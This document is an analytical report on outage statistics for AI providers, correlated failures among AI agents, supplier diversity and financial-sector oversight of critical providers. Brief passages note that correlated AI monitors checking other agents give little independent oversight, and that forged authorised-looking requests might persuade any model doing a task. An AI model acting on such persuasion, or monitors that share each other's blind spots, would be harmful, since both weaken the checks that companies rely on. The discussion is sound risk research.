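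| Service | Average time between incidents | Average length | Time with an open incident | Official downtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | 5.6 days | 2.6 h | 1.9% | 0.18% |
| ChatGPT | 4.0 days | 3.6 h | 3.8% | 0.34% |
| Anthropic API | 5.2 days | 2.8 h | 2.2% | 0.08% |
| Claude | 4.8 days | 3.2 h | 2.7% | 0.16% |

The measures differ by a factor of ten or more because many incidents do not count as outages, and the official method counts a minute of partial outage as 0.3 minutes. Neither measure is wrong, because a company loses the whole minute if its agents use the model that failed and nothing otherwise.

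The same gap appears in newer data. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, built a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 providers between January 2025 and October 2026, using status pages, company reports, outage monitors and news. It includes 709 disruptions at 17 foundation-model companies that affected developers and lasted one to 24 hours. Anthropic had 303 of these, totaling 838 hours, and OpenAI had 175, totaling 887 hours. If each company's own disruptions did not overlap, Anthropic and OpenAI each had a disruption in progress more than 5% of the time. Yet Notebookcheck found official API uptimes of 99.5% for Anthropic and 99.94% for OpenAI over 90 days in mid-2026.

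This choice greatly affects a model's results. If the two providers fail independently, Wu's hours imply that both are disrupted at the same time for about 25 hours a year, while the official uptimes imply a minute and a half.

A company's official figures can omit incidents that it has posted itself. OpenAI's page showed 100% uptime for Codex over the 90 days to 4 September 2026, although the company had posted an incident affecting four Codex components the day before.

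Counts of user complaints are even harder to use. The network-measurement firm Ookla counted days on which complaints about a service exceeded ten times its median. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Ookla* reports that the number of such days for four AI apps in the United States rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* adds that Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. Claude had far more users by then, so the same fault would have produced more complaints. A service with many complaints on an ordinary day also needs a much bigger fault to exceed ten times its median.

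### What caused the failures

Of the disruptions with a stated cause in Wu's registry, 27% came from a cloud supplier, 20% from a new release or configuration change, 19% from overload, 15% from software bugs and 14% from network routing. The cloud figure is relevant to β because it limits how many failures two providers could share through a common cloud. The limit is loose because the backup provider may use a different cloud or a different part of the same one.

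These percentages probably rest on few cases, because 95% of the status reports give no cause. Those cases may also be atypical, since a provider has more reason to explain a failure when its supplier is at fault.

Records from inside a company give a different picture. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied all 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025 in a Microsoft service that runs AI models. About 60% began in the software that runs the model, and 20% in infrastructure such as faulty machines. But *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), also from Microsoft, found that infrastructure was the main cause. The studies may cover different services or classify software and infrastructure failures differently, so a modeller should not combine their percentages.

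About 96% of the incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied affected a single endpoint, the address through which customers reach a model. In Chu and colleagues' data, 72% of Anthropic incidents affected all three of the company's services, while 8% of OpenAI incidents affected all four of its services. These shares must differ partly because the companies build their systems differently. They may also differ because a fault at one small endpoint is less likely to reach a public status page. If so, a model based only on public incidents would make failures look rarer and more widespread than they are.

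### Testing whether outages overlap by chance

The simplest way to look for a common cause is to compare two services' overlapping downtime with what chance would produce. Suppose service A is down for 40 hours a year and service B for 30. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so if the outages are independent, the expected overlap is

40 × 30/8,760 = 0.14 hours,

or about eight minutes. If the records show three hours, that is about 22 times as much as expected. The excess of 2.86 hours is about 10% of B's downtime and 7% of A's, which gives a rough β for each.

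Chance could produce a factor of 22 because outages come in blocks. Suppose every outage lasts two hours, so A has 20 and B has 15. The expected number of overlaps is 20 × 15 × (2 + 2)/8,760, which is also 0.14, and the chance of at least one is 13%. Three hours of overlap would need at least two overlaps, and the chance of that is about 0.9%. If the outages last ten hours instead, A has four and B has three. A single overlap could then produce all three hours, and the chance rises to about 2%. In both cases, an analyst who checked all 136 pairs among 17 providers would expect at least one such result by luck.

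Outages can also overlap because they cluster in working hours. Chu and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic had more incidents on weekdays, and that all the services had most of their incidents between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time. If every outage fell within the 2,080 weekday hours in that window each year, the expected overlap in the example would be 0.58 hours, and three hours would be only about five times the overlap expected by chance. Even providers that share no supplier could have overlapping outages for this reason, perhaps because they release updates and receive the most traffic at the same times of day.

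Chu and colleagues saw no correlation between outages at different providers and concluded that customers could use one provider as a backup for another. Their counts allow a closer check:

| Pair of services | Days on which the second had an outage | Days on which both did | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Claude | 29 | 7 | 3.2 |
| OpenAI API and Anthropic API | 25 | 1 | 1.8 |

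ChatGPT had outages on 11% of all days but on 24% of the days when Claude did. They shared seven outage days, and chance alone would produce at least that many about 4% of the time. This is weak evidence of a link, because a tendency for outages to fall on weekdays could explain much of the overlap. In the extreme case where all outages fell on weekdays, the expected number of shared days would be 4.5, and the chance of at least seven would be about 16%. The calculation also uses ChatGPT's average over its whole record, which began five months before Claude's.

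The APIs, which agents mostly use, show no excess of shared outage days. But one shared day out of 25 is compatible with a true share from near zero to 20%. Two outages on the same day may also be hours apart, so the share of same-day outages is closer to an upper limit on β than an estimate of it.

The Cloudflare outage gives a rough lower limit for β. If it was the only one of Anthropic's 303 disruptions that also affected OpenAI, β would be 0.3%. Undisclosed shared causes would raise the estimate. The public evidence is therefore consistent with the 1–10% that engineers often assume for safety hardware, but it does little to narrow that range.

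The data are much clearer within one provider. Claude had an outage on 24 of the 25 days when Anthropic's API did. A company would have gained almost no protection against outages by using both.

Wu's registry would allow a better test because it records start and end times instead of days and covers many more incidents. It is public, so anyone can calculate the overlaps. An analyst should compare each hour only with similar hours of the week and count each overlap once, however long it lasts. The analyst should also check which service failed first and how much earlier it failed, which helps to distinguish shifted load from a common cause.

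### Estimating the branching ratio from power grids

Grid operators have recorded the time of every line failure for decades, so researchers can estimate the branching ratio R without knowing why each line failed. Ian Dobson did this in *Estimating the Propagation and Extent of Cascading Line Outages from Utility Data with a Branching Process* (2012), using about ten years of records from an American utility.

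The method relies only on timing. A gap of more than an hour between failures starts a new cascade. Within a cascade, a gap of more than a minute starts a new generation. The failures in each generation count as the "parents" of the next, and R is the number of later failures divided by the number of possible parents:

R = (failures in generation 1 + generation 2 + …)/(failures in generation 0 + generation 1 + …).

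As an invented example, suppose a set of cascades has 120 initial failures, followed by 24, 9, 4, 2 and 1 in later generations. R is 40/160, or 0.25, so each initial failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − 0.25), or 1.33, failures, including itself. The ratio between generations rises from 24/120 = 0.2 to 9/24 = 0.375 and then to about 0.5, so a cascade is harder to stop once it is under way.

Dobson found the same general pattern. R averaged well below 1, so most cascades ended quickly, but R was higher in later generations. A branching process with the estimated values reproduced the distribution of cascade sizes fairly well, so planners can estimate the chance of a large cascade from many small ones.

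The method would not work as well for AI services. The formula for R simplifies to

R = 1 − (initial failures)/(all failures),

so it contains no information about who caused what. If a database fails and eight services that need it fail a few minutes later, R is 8/9. If nine services fail one after another, each because of the one before, R is also 8/9. The first is a common cause and the second is a true cascade, and they call for different protection.

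A second problem is that start times can misrepresent which failures caused which. In its summary, AWS dates the trouble with its container services from 11:45 PM, three minutes before the DynamoDB failure that caused it. Dobson's rule would make the container trouble the parent of the database failure. It would also count the load balancer errors, which began at 5:30 AM, as a separate cascade. Grid equipment records failures automatically to the minute, whereas people often choose an incident's start time afterwards. An estimate for agents would need logs that show which agent received which message.

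### Fitting the tail

The largest outages account for much of the total damage. A consultant quoted in InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* put AWS's availability at 99.84% over the year to 25 October 2025 and 99.95% over five years, or about 14 hours of downtime in one year and 22 in five. The October 2025 outage alone would account for nearly all of the one-year downtime and about two thirds of the five-year downtime.

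Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when very large events are much more common than a bell curve would allow. The usual model is a power law. Above some minimum size m, the share of events larger than x is

(x/m)^(−a).

A smaller a means a heavier tail. If a is 2 or less, the variance is infinite in theory, and if a is 1 or less, so is the average, which means that the average of past losses never settles down as records grow longer. For n events with sizes x₁ to xₙ, the standard estimate is

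a = n/[ln(x₁/m) + … + ln(xₙ/m)],

with a standard error of about a/√n.

In *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (2009), Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman set out how to fit a power law properly. They choose the cutoff *m* above which the data best fit a power law, simulate data from the fitted law to check whether the real data could plausibly have come from it, and then test alternatives such as the lognormal distribution. They applied this method to 211 American blackouts between 1984 and 2002, measured by customers who lost power, and estimated an exponent *a* of about 1.3 from the largest 59 or so. A power law fitted well, but they could not rule out a lognormal, which has fewer extreme events.

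Cloud services have far fewer extreme events. AWS publishes a summary when an issue has broad and significant effects on customers, and its list has 18 entries from April 2011 to October 2025. Eleven of them name the Northern Virginia region. Suppose someone measured the size of all 18 and also found a = 1.3. The standard error would be about 0.3, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.9. The probability that the next event is at least 100 times the minimum size would then be between 0.016% and 4%, a 250-fold range. Because the range for a includes values below 1, an insurer also would not know whether the average loss is finite.

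The lengths of AI outages look heavy-tailed too. The median Claude incident in Chu and colleagues' data lasted 0.9 hours, whereas the mean was 3.2 hours. But a single power law does not fit well. Of OpenAI's incidents, 26% lasted more than three hours and 8% more than ten, which corresponds to an exponent a of about 1. If that pattern continued, about 3% would last more than a day, but 6% did. Some of those may be long-running minor faults or reports that staff forgot to close. Part of Wu's analysis excludes 18 records longer than 24 hours because they concerned administrative and compliance functions. Decisions about a few such records can determine the estimate of the tail.

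To measure the size of an outage, a cascade model needs the number of organisations that stopped as well as the outage's length. Public incident reports rarely include that number.

### Headroom and demand

Providers do not publish their headroom, but outages at their rivals give some evidence of it. Suppose a provider with 30% of the market fails, half its demand moves to the other providers, and customers send each request once. Under the failover condition, the survivors need at least 0.5 × 0.3/0.7, or 21%, of headroom. If none of them slows down, they had at least that much at that hour, and if one fails, it probably had less. A series of outages could narrow the estimate, but only if someone knew how much demand moved. Gateway companies are the most likely to have those figures.

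A provider with idle servers can still fail if the network connection to them is full. In a report on a regional network disruption, OpenAI promises better capacity planning for its private network links and shared infrastructure limits.

Wu indirectly measures how much work stops during an outage. The Ethereum blockchain publicly records when traders release new trading programs and when existing programs trade. During OpenAI outages, releases fell to 68% of the normal rate (plausible range 48–94%). Existing programs traded at 99% of the normal rate across all providers' outages, which makes sense because they must act in milliseconds and do not wait for a language model.

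After an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of traders releasing programs fell by about a third on the same day, but by only about 15% over four days, because some traders had only delayed their releases. The traders who carried on may have switched to another model or may never have used the one that failed. The blockchain does not record which, so the share of demand that moves to another model cannot be estimated from the study.

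### What the records miss

Providers decide what to post on their status pages, and Notebookcheck reports that these pages regularly lag behind users' complaints. Some incidents never appear there, such as the Gemini failures that outside monitors detected on 3 September 2026.

Researchers can estimate how many incidents are missing from outage records by comparing two separate lists, using a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose a provider lists 50 incidents, an outside monitor detects 40, and 25 appear in both. The monitor detected half of the provider's incidents. If it also detected half of all incidents, there were about 80 in total, and because the two lists together cover 65, about 15 appear on neither. The real number is probably higher, because large outages are more likely than small ones to appear on both lists.

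Companies also differ in how much they publish. In *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports*, Chu, Ilager and colleagues (2026) collected 2,186 reports from Google Cloud for 2016–2021 but only 127 from Microsoft Azure for 2019–2024. Azure is unlikely to have been that much more reliable. When they used language models to extract details from the reports, even the best results for AWS had the wrong end time in more than a tenth of cases, which is enough to distort a study of outage lengths.

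A customer's outage can continue after the provider's record ends. *FailureAtlas* describes a fault in which a gateway counts requests in progress but fails to subtract those interrupted by a provider's outage. The count stays too high, so the gateway may keep rejecting requests after the provider recovers.

AI services also change faster than outage records accumulate. The Uptime Institute (2026) reports that Claude's API was available 99.05% of the time in the 90 days to late April 2026. Four months later, Notebookcheck reported 99.5%, about half the downtime. Their suppliers change too. Chu and colleagues suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic failed separately because one used Microsoft's cloud and the other Google's, but Anthropic has since rented computing capacity from SpaceX as well.

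Using only recent data helps with this problem but leaves even fewer extreme events. If an event has not happened in n years, the 95% upper confidence bound on its yearly rate is about 3/n. Four years without a disaster are therefore compatible with an average rate of three disasters every four years. This bound also assumes that the system stayed the same over the whole period.

Finally, outage records contain almost nothing about wrong answers. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that some companies that host open models returned a success code along with an error message, so a monitor that counts codes would record the service as working. AWS had a related problem in October 2025. Its customer support site could bypass an internal system that failed to respond, but that system returned invalid data instead, and the site locked out legitimate users.

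Tests of how often models make the same mistakes are the best substitute for such records, but they do not show how many companies act on those mistakes.

### Values for a model

| Parameter | Best public record | Value found | What may not transfer to agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage rate | Wu | 303 disruptions at Anthropic and 175 at OpenAI in 22 months | An agent may use a model or product that kept working |
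| Outage length | Chu and colleagues' 2025 study | Median about 1 hour, average about 3 | Data end in August 2024, and agents may recover later than providers |
| Common-cause share, β | Shared outage days and the Cloudflare outage | Roughly 0.3% to 20% | Providers have changed suppliers since 2024 |
| Transmission probability | Experiments on teams of agents | 0.37 to 0.92 per link and round | Agents at different companies may trust each other less |
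| Branching ratio, R | Dobson's power grid data | Well below 1, but rising as a cascade continues | Power lines do not read each other's messages |
| Headroom, α | None published | Unknown; overload was 19% of stated causes in Wu's registry | Spare capacity varies by hour and by model |
| Share of demand that moves | Wu's trading data | Unknown; a third fewer new programs during OpenAI outages | Traders may behave differently from other companies |
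| Tail of outage sizes, a | American blackouts | About 1.3 | Number of households without power, not companies without agents |

Because β is so uncertain, a modeller can learn more by running the whole range than by choosing one value. The public records do not rule out a β of 0.3% or one of 20%. If two providers are each down 0.5% of the time, they are down together for about 21 minutes a year at β = 0.3%, mostly by coincidence, and for almost nine hours a year at β = 20%.

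## What diversity of suppliers buys and what it costs

Companies can diversify their AI suppliers in two ways. A company can cut its own downtime by adding a backup provider, so that its agents keep working when its usual one fails. Companies can also choose different providers from one another, so that a failure stops only some of them. This leaves each company's downtime unchanged and affects only how many are down at once.

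### A backup inside one company

If two providers are each down 0.5% of the time and fail independently, a backup cuts the company's downtime 200-fold, to 0.0025%. If common causes account for 10% of each provider's downtime (β = 10%), the backup cuts the company's downtime only about tenfold, to 0.052%. Public records are consistent with values of β from 0.3% to 20%, which give reductions from about 125-fold down to about fivefold. The reduction cannot exceed 1/β, however reliable the providers are.

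A third provider adds little if the common cause affects it too. With β at 10%, it would cut the company's downtime by about ten minutes a year. Replacing the backup with one that shares only 5% of the main provider's failures would cut it by more than two hours. A company that can make only one improvement should therefore usually look for a more independent backup rather than add another, although hidden shared layers make it hard to tell which backup is more independent.

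### Spreading companies over several providers

Now suppose that companies have no backups but divide equally among four independent providers, each down 0.5% of the time. The table gives the time per year that each share of companies is down.

| Companies down at once | All on one provider | Divided among four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,716 hours | 8,586 hours |
| A quarter | – | 173 hours |
| Half | – | 1.3 hours |
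| Three quarters | – | 16 seconds |
| All | 44 hours | 0.02 seconds |

The average share of companies down is 0.5% with one provider or four. With four, at least some companies are down almost 2% of the time instead of 0.5%, but all companies are practically never down at once. Faults common to all four providers weaken this benefit too. If such faults caused 10% of each provider's downtime, every company would be down at once for more than four hours a year.

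The benefit of spreading companies across providers depends on how total harm grows with the number of companies affected. If an outage harms each company equally regardless of what happens to the others, total harm is the same in both columns. Spreading helps if total harm grows faster than the number affected. For example, a hospital that loses its scheduling agents can send patients to its neighbours, unless they have lost theirs too. If harm is proportional to the square of the share affected, using four providers cuts expected harm to about a quarter of what it would be with one.

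Using different providers is a disadvantage for companies that need each other. A delivery might require a port, a haulier, a customs broker and a bank, none of which can work without its agents. If each provider is down 0.5% of the time, outages hold up the delivery 0.5% of the time when all four companies share a provider, and about 2% of the time when each uses a different one. As with the services that a single agent requires, failures do less harm when they happen at the same time.

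The choice of risk measure can hide the difference between using one provider and using four. Over the worst 5% of hours, expected shortfall is 10% of companies down in both cases, because those hours include every outage and the average share of companies down across all hours is the same. Over the worst 0.1% of hours, it is 100% with one provider and about 29% with four. A regulator who worries about total outages has to look at only the very worst hours to see the benefit of spreading companies across providers.

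### Routes that avoid a shared weakness

Agents at different companies also pass work to each other through third-party agents. Two separate routes can still fail together if the same provider's model runs an agent on each.

Krause, Danziger and Zlatić (2015), in *Optimal redundancy against disjoint vulnerabilities in networks*, developed a version of percolation for this problem. They give each node one color, which represents a weakness such as its owner or country, and all nodes of the same color can fail together. Two nodes are color-avoiding connected if, for every color, some path between them has no intermediate node of that color. The path can be different for each color.

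For example, let the colors be three model providers, A, B and C. An insurer's agent can reach a bank's agent by two routes:

- through a broker's agent (A) and then an assessor's agent (B)
- through a surveyor's agent (B) and then a payment firm's agent (C)

The routes have no agent in common. The surveyor's route still works if A fails, and the broker's route still works if C fails, but neither works if B fails. The companies can fix this without adding an agent if the broker's agent sends work directly to the payment firm's agent. This creates a route that uses only A and C, so the insurer and the bank become color-avoiding connected. They still lose contact if any two providers fail together, because every route uses two of them.

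Krause and colleagues find the safe part of a larger network by removing one color at a time. For each color, they keep the largest connected part of what remains, plus any node linked directly to it. The nodes they keep for every color can all reach each other whichever color fails.

In a large random network with C equally common colors, removing one color leaves each node with an average of k(C − 1)/C links, where k is the average before removal. A giant component survives only if that number is above 1, so the condition is

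k > C/(C − 1).

A network with two colors needs more than 2 links per node, one with three needs more than 1.5, and one with ten needs more than 1.11, so the benefit of adding colors shrinks quickly. *Color-avoiding percolation* (Krause, Danziger and Zlatić, 2016) extended the theory to unequal colors and found that the most common ones determine the threshold, while rare ones hardly matter. If the largest color has a share s, the number of links per node, k, must exceed 1/(1 − s). At a 60% share, the network needs more than 2.5 links per node, however many small providers divide the other 40%.

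Kadović, Krause and colleagues (2018), in *Bond and site color-avoiding percolation in scale free networks*, added random failures and allowed links, as well as nodes, to have colors. A link's color could represent the gateway or network operator that carries a message. They found that withstanding the loss of any one color multiplies the share of links that must survive random failures by 1/(1 − s), where s is the largest color's share of links. An ordinary random network with an average of four links per node keeps a giant component until it has lost 75% of its links. To withstand the loss of any one color as well, it can lose at most 62.5% with three equal colors, and 37.5% if the largest color has a 60% share.

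Hubs are a disadvantage here, although they help against random failures. In Krause and colleagues' first paper, networks with a few hubs had a smaller safe part than random networks with the same average number of links. They also applied the method to a 2013 map of the internet, with a color for each country. Routers in the United States were less likely than those in less well-connected countries to have routes that could avoid any one country, presumably because many American routers connect only through other American ones.

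These results come from random networks and the internet map, and nobody has measured them for agents. Three of the assumptions need particular care:

- **The end nodes are safe.** Krause and colleagues had eavesdropping in mind, where a sender can trust itself. In an outage, an insurer whose own agent runs on B stops when B does, whatever routes it has.
- **Each node has exactly one weakness.** An agent needs a model, a cloud and often a gateway, and a fault in any of them can stop it. An agent with a backup model doesn't fit the scheme either.
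- **The colors are correct.** If A and C rent the same data centre, they are really one color for that fault, and the route from the broker to the payment firm adds no protection against it.

The method is still a useful check on a map of real agents, because removing one provider at a time is easy. An analyst could also remove each cloud and each gateway in turn.

### Common risk without a common supplier

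Agents might share a risk even if they share no supplier, as in Theorem 2.18 of Nagaraj and Lee, where they copy each other more under stress. In the paper's illustration, the average loss over the worst 5% of outcomes is 0.292, compared with 0.173 over all outcomes. The gap remains however many agents there are, and switching suppliers doesn't reduce it because it comes from the agents copying each other.

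The theorem suggests separating agents into groups that respond only to their own members. If each group faces independent conditions, 16 groups reduce the gap from about 0.12 to 0.023, and 64 reduce it to 0.011. A market panic would reach every group at once, so the reduction would be smaller in practice. Companies could also design agents that don't become more deferential under pressure, which would remove the cause of the gap.

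The best evidence on whether agents follow each other in markets comes from *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, in which Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a laboratory experiment that other researchers had run with 32 financial professionals. An asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees earlier trades and the current price, and decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 or Amazon's Nova Pro.

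The agents followed the crowd less than human professionals did. They traded on their own signals in 61% of decisions in one version of the game and 97% in another, compared with 46% and 51% for the professionals. Relying on their own signals was partly a mistake. One agent bought at 15.52 after a bad signal, reasoning that the signal alone implied a value of 30. It ignored four earlier sales in a row, which suggested that other traders had bad signals too.

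The agents behaved differently once the researchers told them when following the crowd would pay. In one version, it paid in 82% of decisions and the agents did it in 47%. Nagaraj and Lee say such agents left most of these opportunities unused, but the figures imply that they took more than half. In another version, where the price never moved, following the crowd paid in 51% of decisions and the agents did it in 44%. A company's instructions can therefore make its agents far more likely to copy others.

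Theorem 2.18 assumes that agents defer more under stress. If they don't, the risk it describes doesn't exist. Neither of Hansen and Lee's results tests this assumption, because they did not compare calm conditions with stressful ones. Their models are also much weaker than those of late 2026, and all the traders in a session ran on the same one. As of August 2026, Nagaraj and Lee knew of no experiment that had tested the assumption.

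Persuasion may be another risk that remains after a change of supplier. Nagaraj and Lee point out that attack code written for one system often fails on another, whereas a false request that looks authorised is written for a task and might work on any model that does that task. They have not measured how often it would work.

### Does sharing a model make decisions worse?

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that a shared algorithm can lower the quality of decisions even when nothing goes wrong and the algorithm is better than what it replaces. This is an argument against everyone using the same model, in addition to the risk of outages and faulty updates.

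In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. A firm can rank the applicants itself or use an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked applicant still available.

For an invented example, suppose there are three applicants, and only one is any good. A firm's own ranking puts the good applicant first 50% of the time, second 25% and third 25%. The shared algorithm does so 60%, 20% and 20% of the time. A firm's chance of hiring the good applicant is then:

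| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 47.5% | 40.0% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both use it, each has a 40% chance of hiring the good applicant, slightly less than if neither used it. If the algorithm ranks the good applicant last, both firms miss them, whereas with two independent rankings, the other firm may still hire them. The firms do best in total when only one uses the algorithm.

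Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that, under two conditions, some more accurate algorithm has this effect no matter how accurate the firms' own rankings are. One is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best applicant, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. The other is that the firm that chooses second does better when its rival uses a less accurate ranking. The theorem does not cover every more accurate algorithm, since one that was nearly always right would help both firms.

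Raghavan later co-wrote a partial defence of shared algorithms, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), which rejects the common objection that sharing an algorithm shuts more people out of work. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. If three people apply for two jobs, an applicant about whom nothing else is known has a one in three chance of missing out in either case. Kim and colleagues' simulation, in which a shared model left 75% of applicants without an interview, doesn't contradict this, because the argument is about the number of people who get jobs, not interviews.

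Hedden and Raghavan also argue that discrimination may be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in the combined results of many. They are more concerned that a shared algorithm removes independent opinions and tends to favour familiar types of candidate over uncertain ones. They suggest an ensemble, a single algorithm that combines many different ones. It could decide at least as well as the separate algorithms, though they are unsure whether it is practical.

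The disagreement depends largely on whether total losses are fixed. In hiring, rejecting one applicant leaves a place for another. When a thousand claims agents misread the same clause, no place opens for anyone else, so the argument about a fixed number of jobs doesn't apply to that kind of failure. An ensemble could reduce such mistakes, but if every company rented the same one, an outage would stop them all.

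Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, asked whether a developer with only one dataset can train several models that seldom all fail on the same case. The answer depends on why they fail. If the cause is chance in the training process, training again with different random choices can help. For a class of learning methods called replicable, the probability that all the models fail falls exponentially with the number of models. (A replicable method usually produces the same model from different samples if its random choices stay the same.)

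Adding more models doesn't help if the data they are trained on lack the relevant cases. Suppose one person in a thousand belongs to a group that needs different treatment. A random sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group, and every model trained on it may make the same mistake. With 5,000 records, the chance is 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, developers can't avoid this need for more data.

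Their theorems cover programs that sort cases into two classes, and they did not test foundation models. The distinction may still help explain why models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. A company that switches suppliers gets a model from a different training process, but the new model's training data may have the same gaps.

### What diversity costs

One drawback of using several suppliers is that some tasks may go to a weaker model. Suppose the best model makes mistakes on 2% of a company's tasks and the alternative on 4%. A company that divides 10,000 tasks equally between them gets 300 mistakes instead of 200. If the best model is down 0.5% of the time and the company uses the alternative only then, it gets only about one extra mistake. Using the weaker model every day can therefore do more harm than the outages it prevents.

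A model kept in reserve is also less likely to work when the company needs it. The agents' instructions may suit only the main model, a login may have expired, or the backup account's limit may be too low. Suppose β is 10% and the switch works only 80% of the time. The company is then down about 0.14% of the time, and the backup reduces its downtime by a factor of 3.5 instead of ten. Even if β were zero, the factor would be only about five. For this company, making the switch reliable would reduce downtime more than finding a more independent provider.

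Making a backup provider reliable takes regular work, because either provider can change its model. The company has to repeat its tests on both, check that each can use the same tools, and practise switching providers partway through a task. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes it as a severe liability for a bank or insurer to depend on one irreplaceable model provider with no rehearsed way to continue without it, even if the model is accurate, fair and well documented. Sending a small share of ordinary work to the backup would keep it tested, but would somewhat reduce quality.

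More suppliers also give attackers more ways in, for example when a company installs three model libraries instead of one. The company can limit the damage by giving a backup supplier only the data and permissions it needs.

Because diversity costs money, companies may want to use it first where a shared mistake would do most harm. One candidate is the agents that check other agents' work. Nagaraj and Lee show that if N monitors have equally noisy readings with a correlation of r, averaging them is only as good as averaging

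N/[1 + (N − 1)r]

independent monitors. With r = 0.3, ten monitors are worth 2.7 independent ones, and no number of them is worth more than 3.3. A different model is one way to lower r, but the differences measured between model families have been modest. A check that uses no language model, such as a rule that limits the size of a payment, may be more independent.

### Why companies may buy too little of it

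A company that buys a backup gets the benefit, so it has a good reason to pay. But a company that moves from the most popular provider to a less popular one is down just as often as before, and the reduced risk of a total outage benefits everyone else. If the popular provider is even slightly better or cheaper, each company has a reason to stay.

Nicholas Beale and colleagues described a similar conflict among banks in *Individual versus Systemic Risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (2011). A bank that invests in many kinds of assets is less likely to fail. But if all banks diversify in the same way, they hold the same investments and tend to fail together.

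Companies with backups can follow the same pattern. Suppose each chooses a main provider and a backup from four independent providers, each down 0.5% of the time. Any pair gives a company about 13 minutes of downtime a year. If every company picks the same pair, they are all down during the same 13 minutes, and whenever the main provider fails, they all switch to the same backup, which may not have enough spare capacity. If they divide equally among the six possible pairs, they are all down together for only 0.02 seconds a year. Spreading out this way doesn't hurt any company if the providers are equally good, but no company gains enough from it to arrange it.

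Nagaraj and Lee prove in Theorem 5.22 that firms choosing their own security budgets spend too little on preventing compromises that could spread to others. Each firm counts the harm to itself, including harm that returns through other firms, but ignores the harm to everyone else. The shortfall in its spending is proportional to how far a compromise could travel from that firm. In a simulated network of 200 firms, the harm to others averaged about two and a half times the firm's own. Requiring each firm to spend the amount that was best for the group reduced the expected total harm by 39%.

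In this model, a firm's best choice doesn't depend on what the others do, so better communication between firms would not solve the problem. Kleinberg and Raghavan's firms are in the same position, since each prefers the algorithm whatever its rival does. Theorem 5.22 is about prevention rather than the choice of supplier, so it supports the argument about diversity only by analogy.

A company's choice of provider can also affect how often that provider is attacked. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's models, an attacker chooses between a shared supplier and a single company. The supplier is harder to break into, but a successful attack does more damage the more customers it has. With their illustrative numbers, a criminal who wants money prefers the supplier once it has 36 customers, while an attacker who mainly wants to cause damage prefers it once it has five.

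If the chance of an attack is proportional to a supplier's size, as one version of this model assumes, spreading companies across several suppliers lowers even the average loss. Four suppliers of equal size would each face a quarter of the risk that a single large one faces, and each successful attack would reach only a quarter of the companies. The expected share of companies affected would be a quarter of what it is with one supplier. The argument is weaker if large suppliers have better security than small ones, a difference the model treats separately as a cost to the attacker.

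### Supervising suppliers that many companies need

Customers can't do much to protect a supplier they all share. Nagaraj and Lee therefore argue that financial supervisors should oversee such suppliers directly and limit how much the industry relies on any one of them. Britain and the European Union already have laws for direct oversight.

In Britain, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets the Treasury designate a company as a critical third party if its failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the two main financial regulators published joint rules for these companies in November 2024. The Treasury can designate a model provider, but the rules apply only once it has done so. Shelby wrote in July 2026 that commentators expected major AI and cloud providers to be designated.

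The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to test their technology, report serious incidents and manage the risks from suppliers. Shelby explains that these duties cover AI systems that support a financial service, as they do any other technology. DORA also gives European supervisors direct oversight of suppliers they designate as critical. They published their first list of these suppliers in November 2025 and update it every year. The first list had 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but none whose main business was developing foundation models.

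The cloud companies on that list also sell access to models, so European supervisors can examine part of the route between an agent and its model even if they have not designated the model's developer. They might miss a fault in a model that a bank buys directly from its developer. Both laws also apply only to finance. Hospitals and airlines that use the same model may benefit if a supervisor makes the provider more reliable, but neither law requires them to plan for losing the model.

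Oversight may make a widely used provider less likely to fail, but just as many companies would stop if it did, so oversight can't replace diversity of suppliers. Designating a provider for oversight could even attract customers who take the designation as a sign of safety. A limit on market share would directly reduce the number of companies affected, but it would force some companies to use a model they consider worse.

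Existing rules for individual firms also deal better with outages than with wrong answers. British financial firms must identify their important services and decide how much disruption to each they can tolerate, often expressed as a length of time. Shelby gives the example of a lender whose credit model becomes less accurate as the lender attracts a new type of customer. The model answers every application promptly, so the lender never exceeds a limit measured in hours. To detect the problem, the lender would have to compare the model's decisions with how the loans turned out, and decide in advance how inaccurate the model can become before the service counts as failed.
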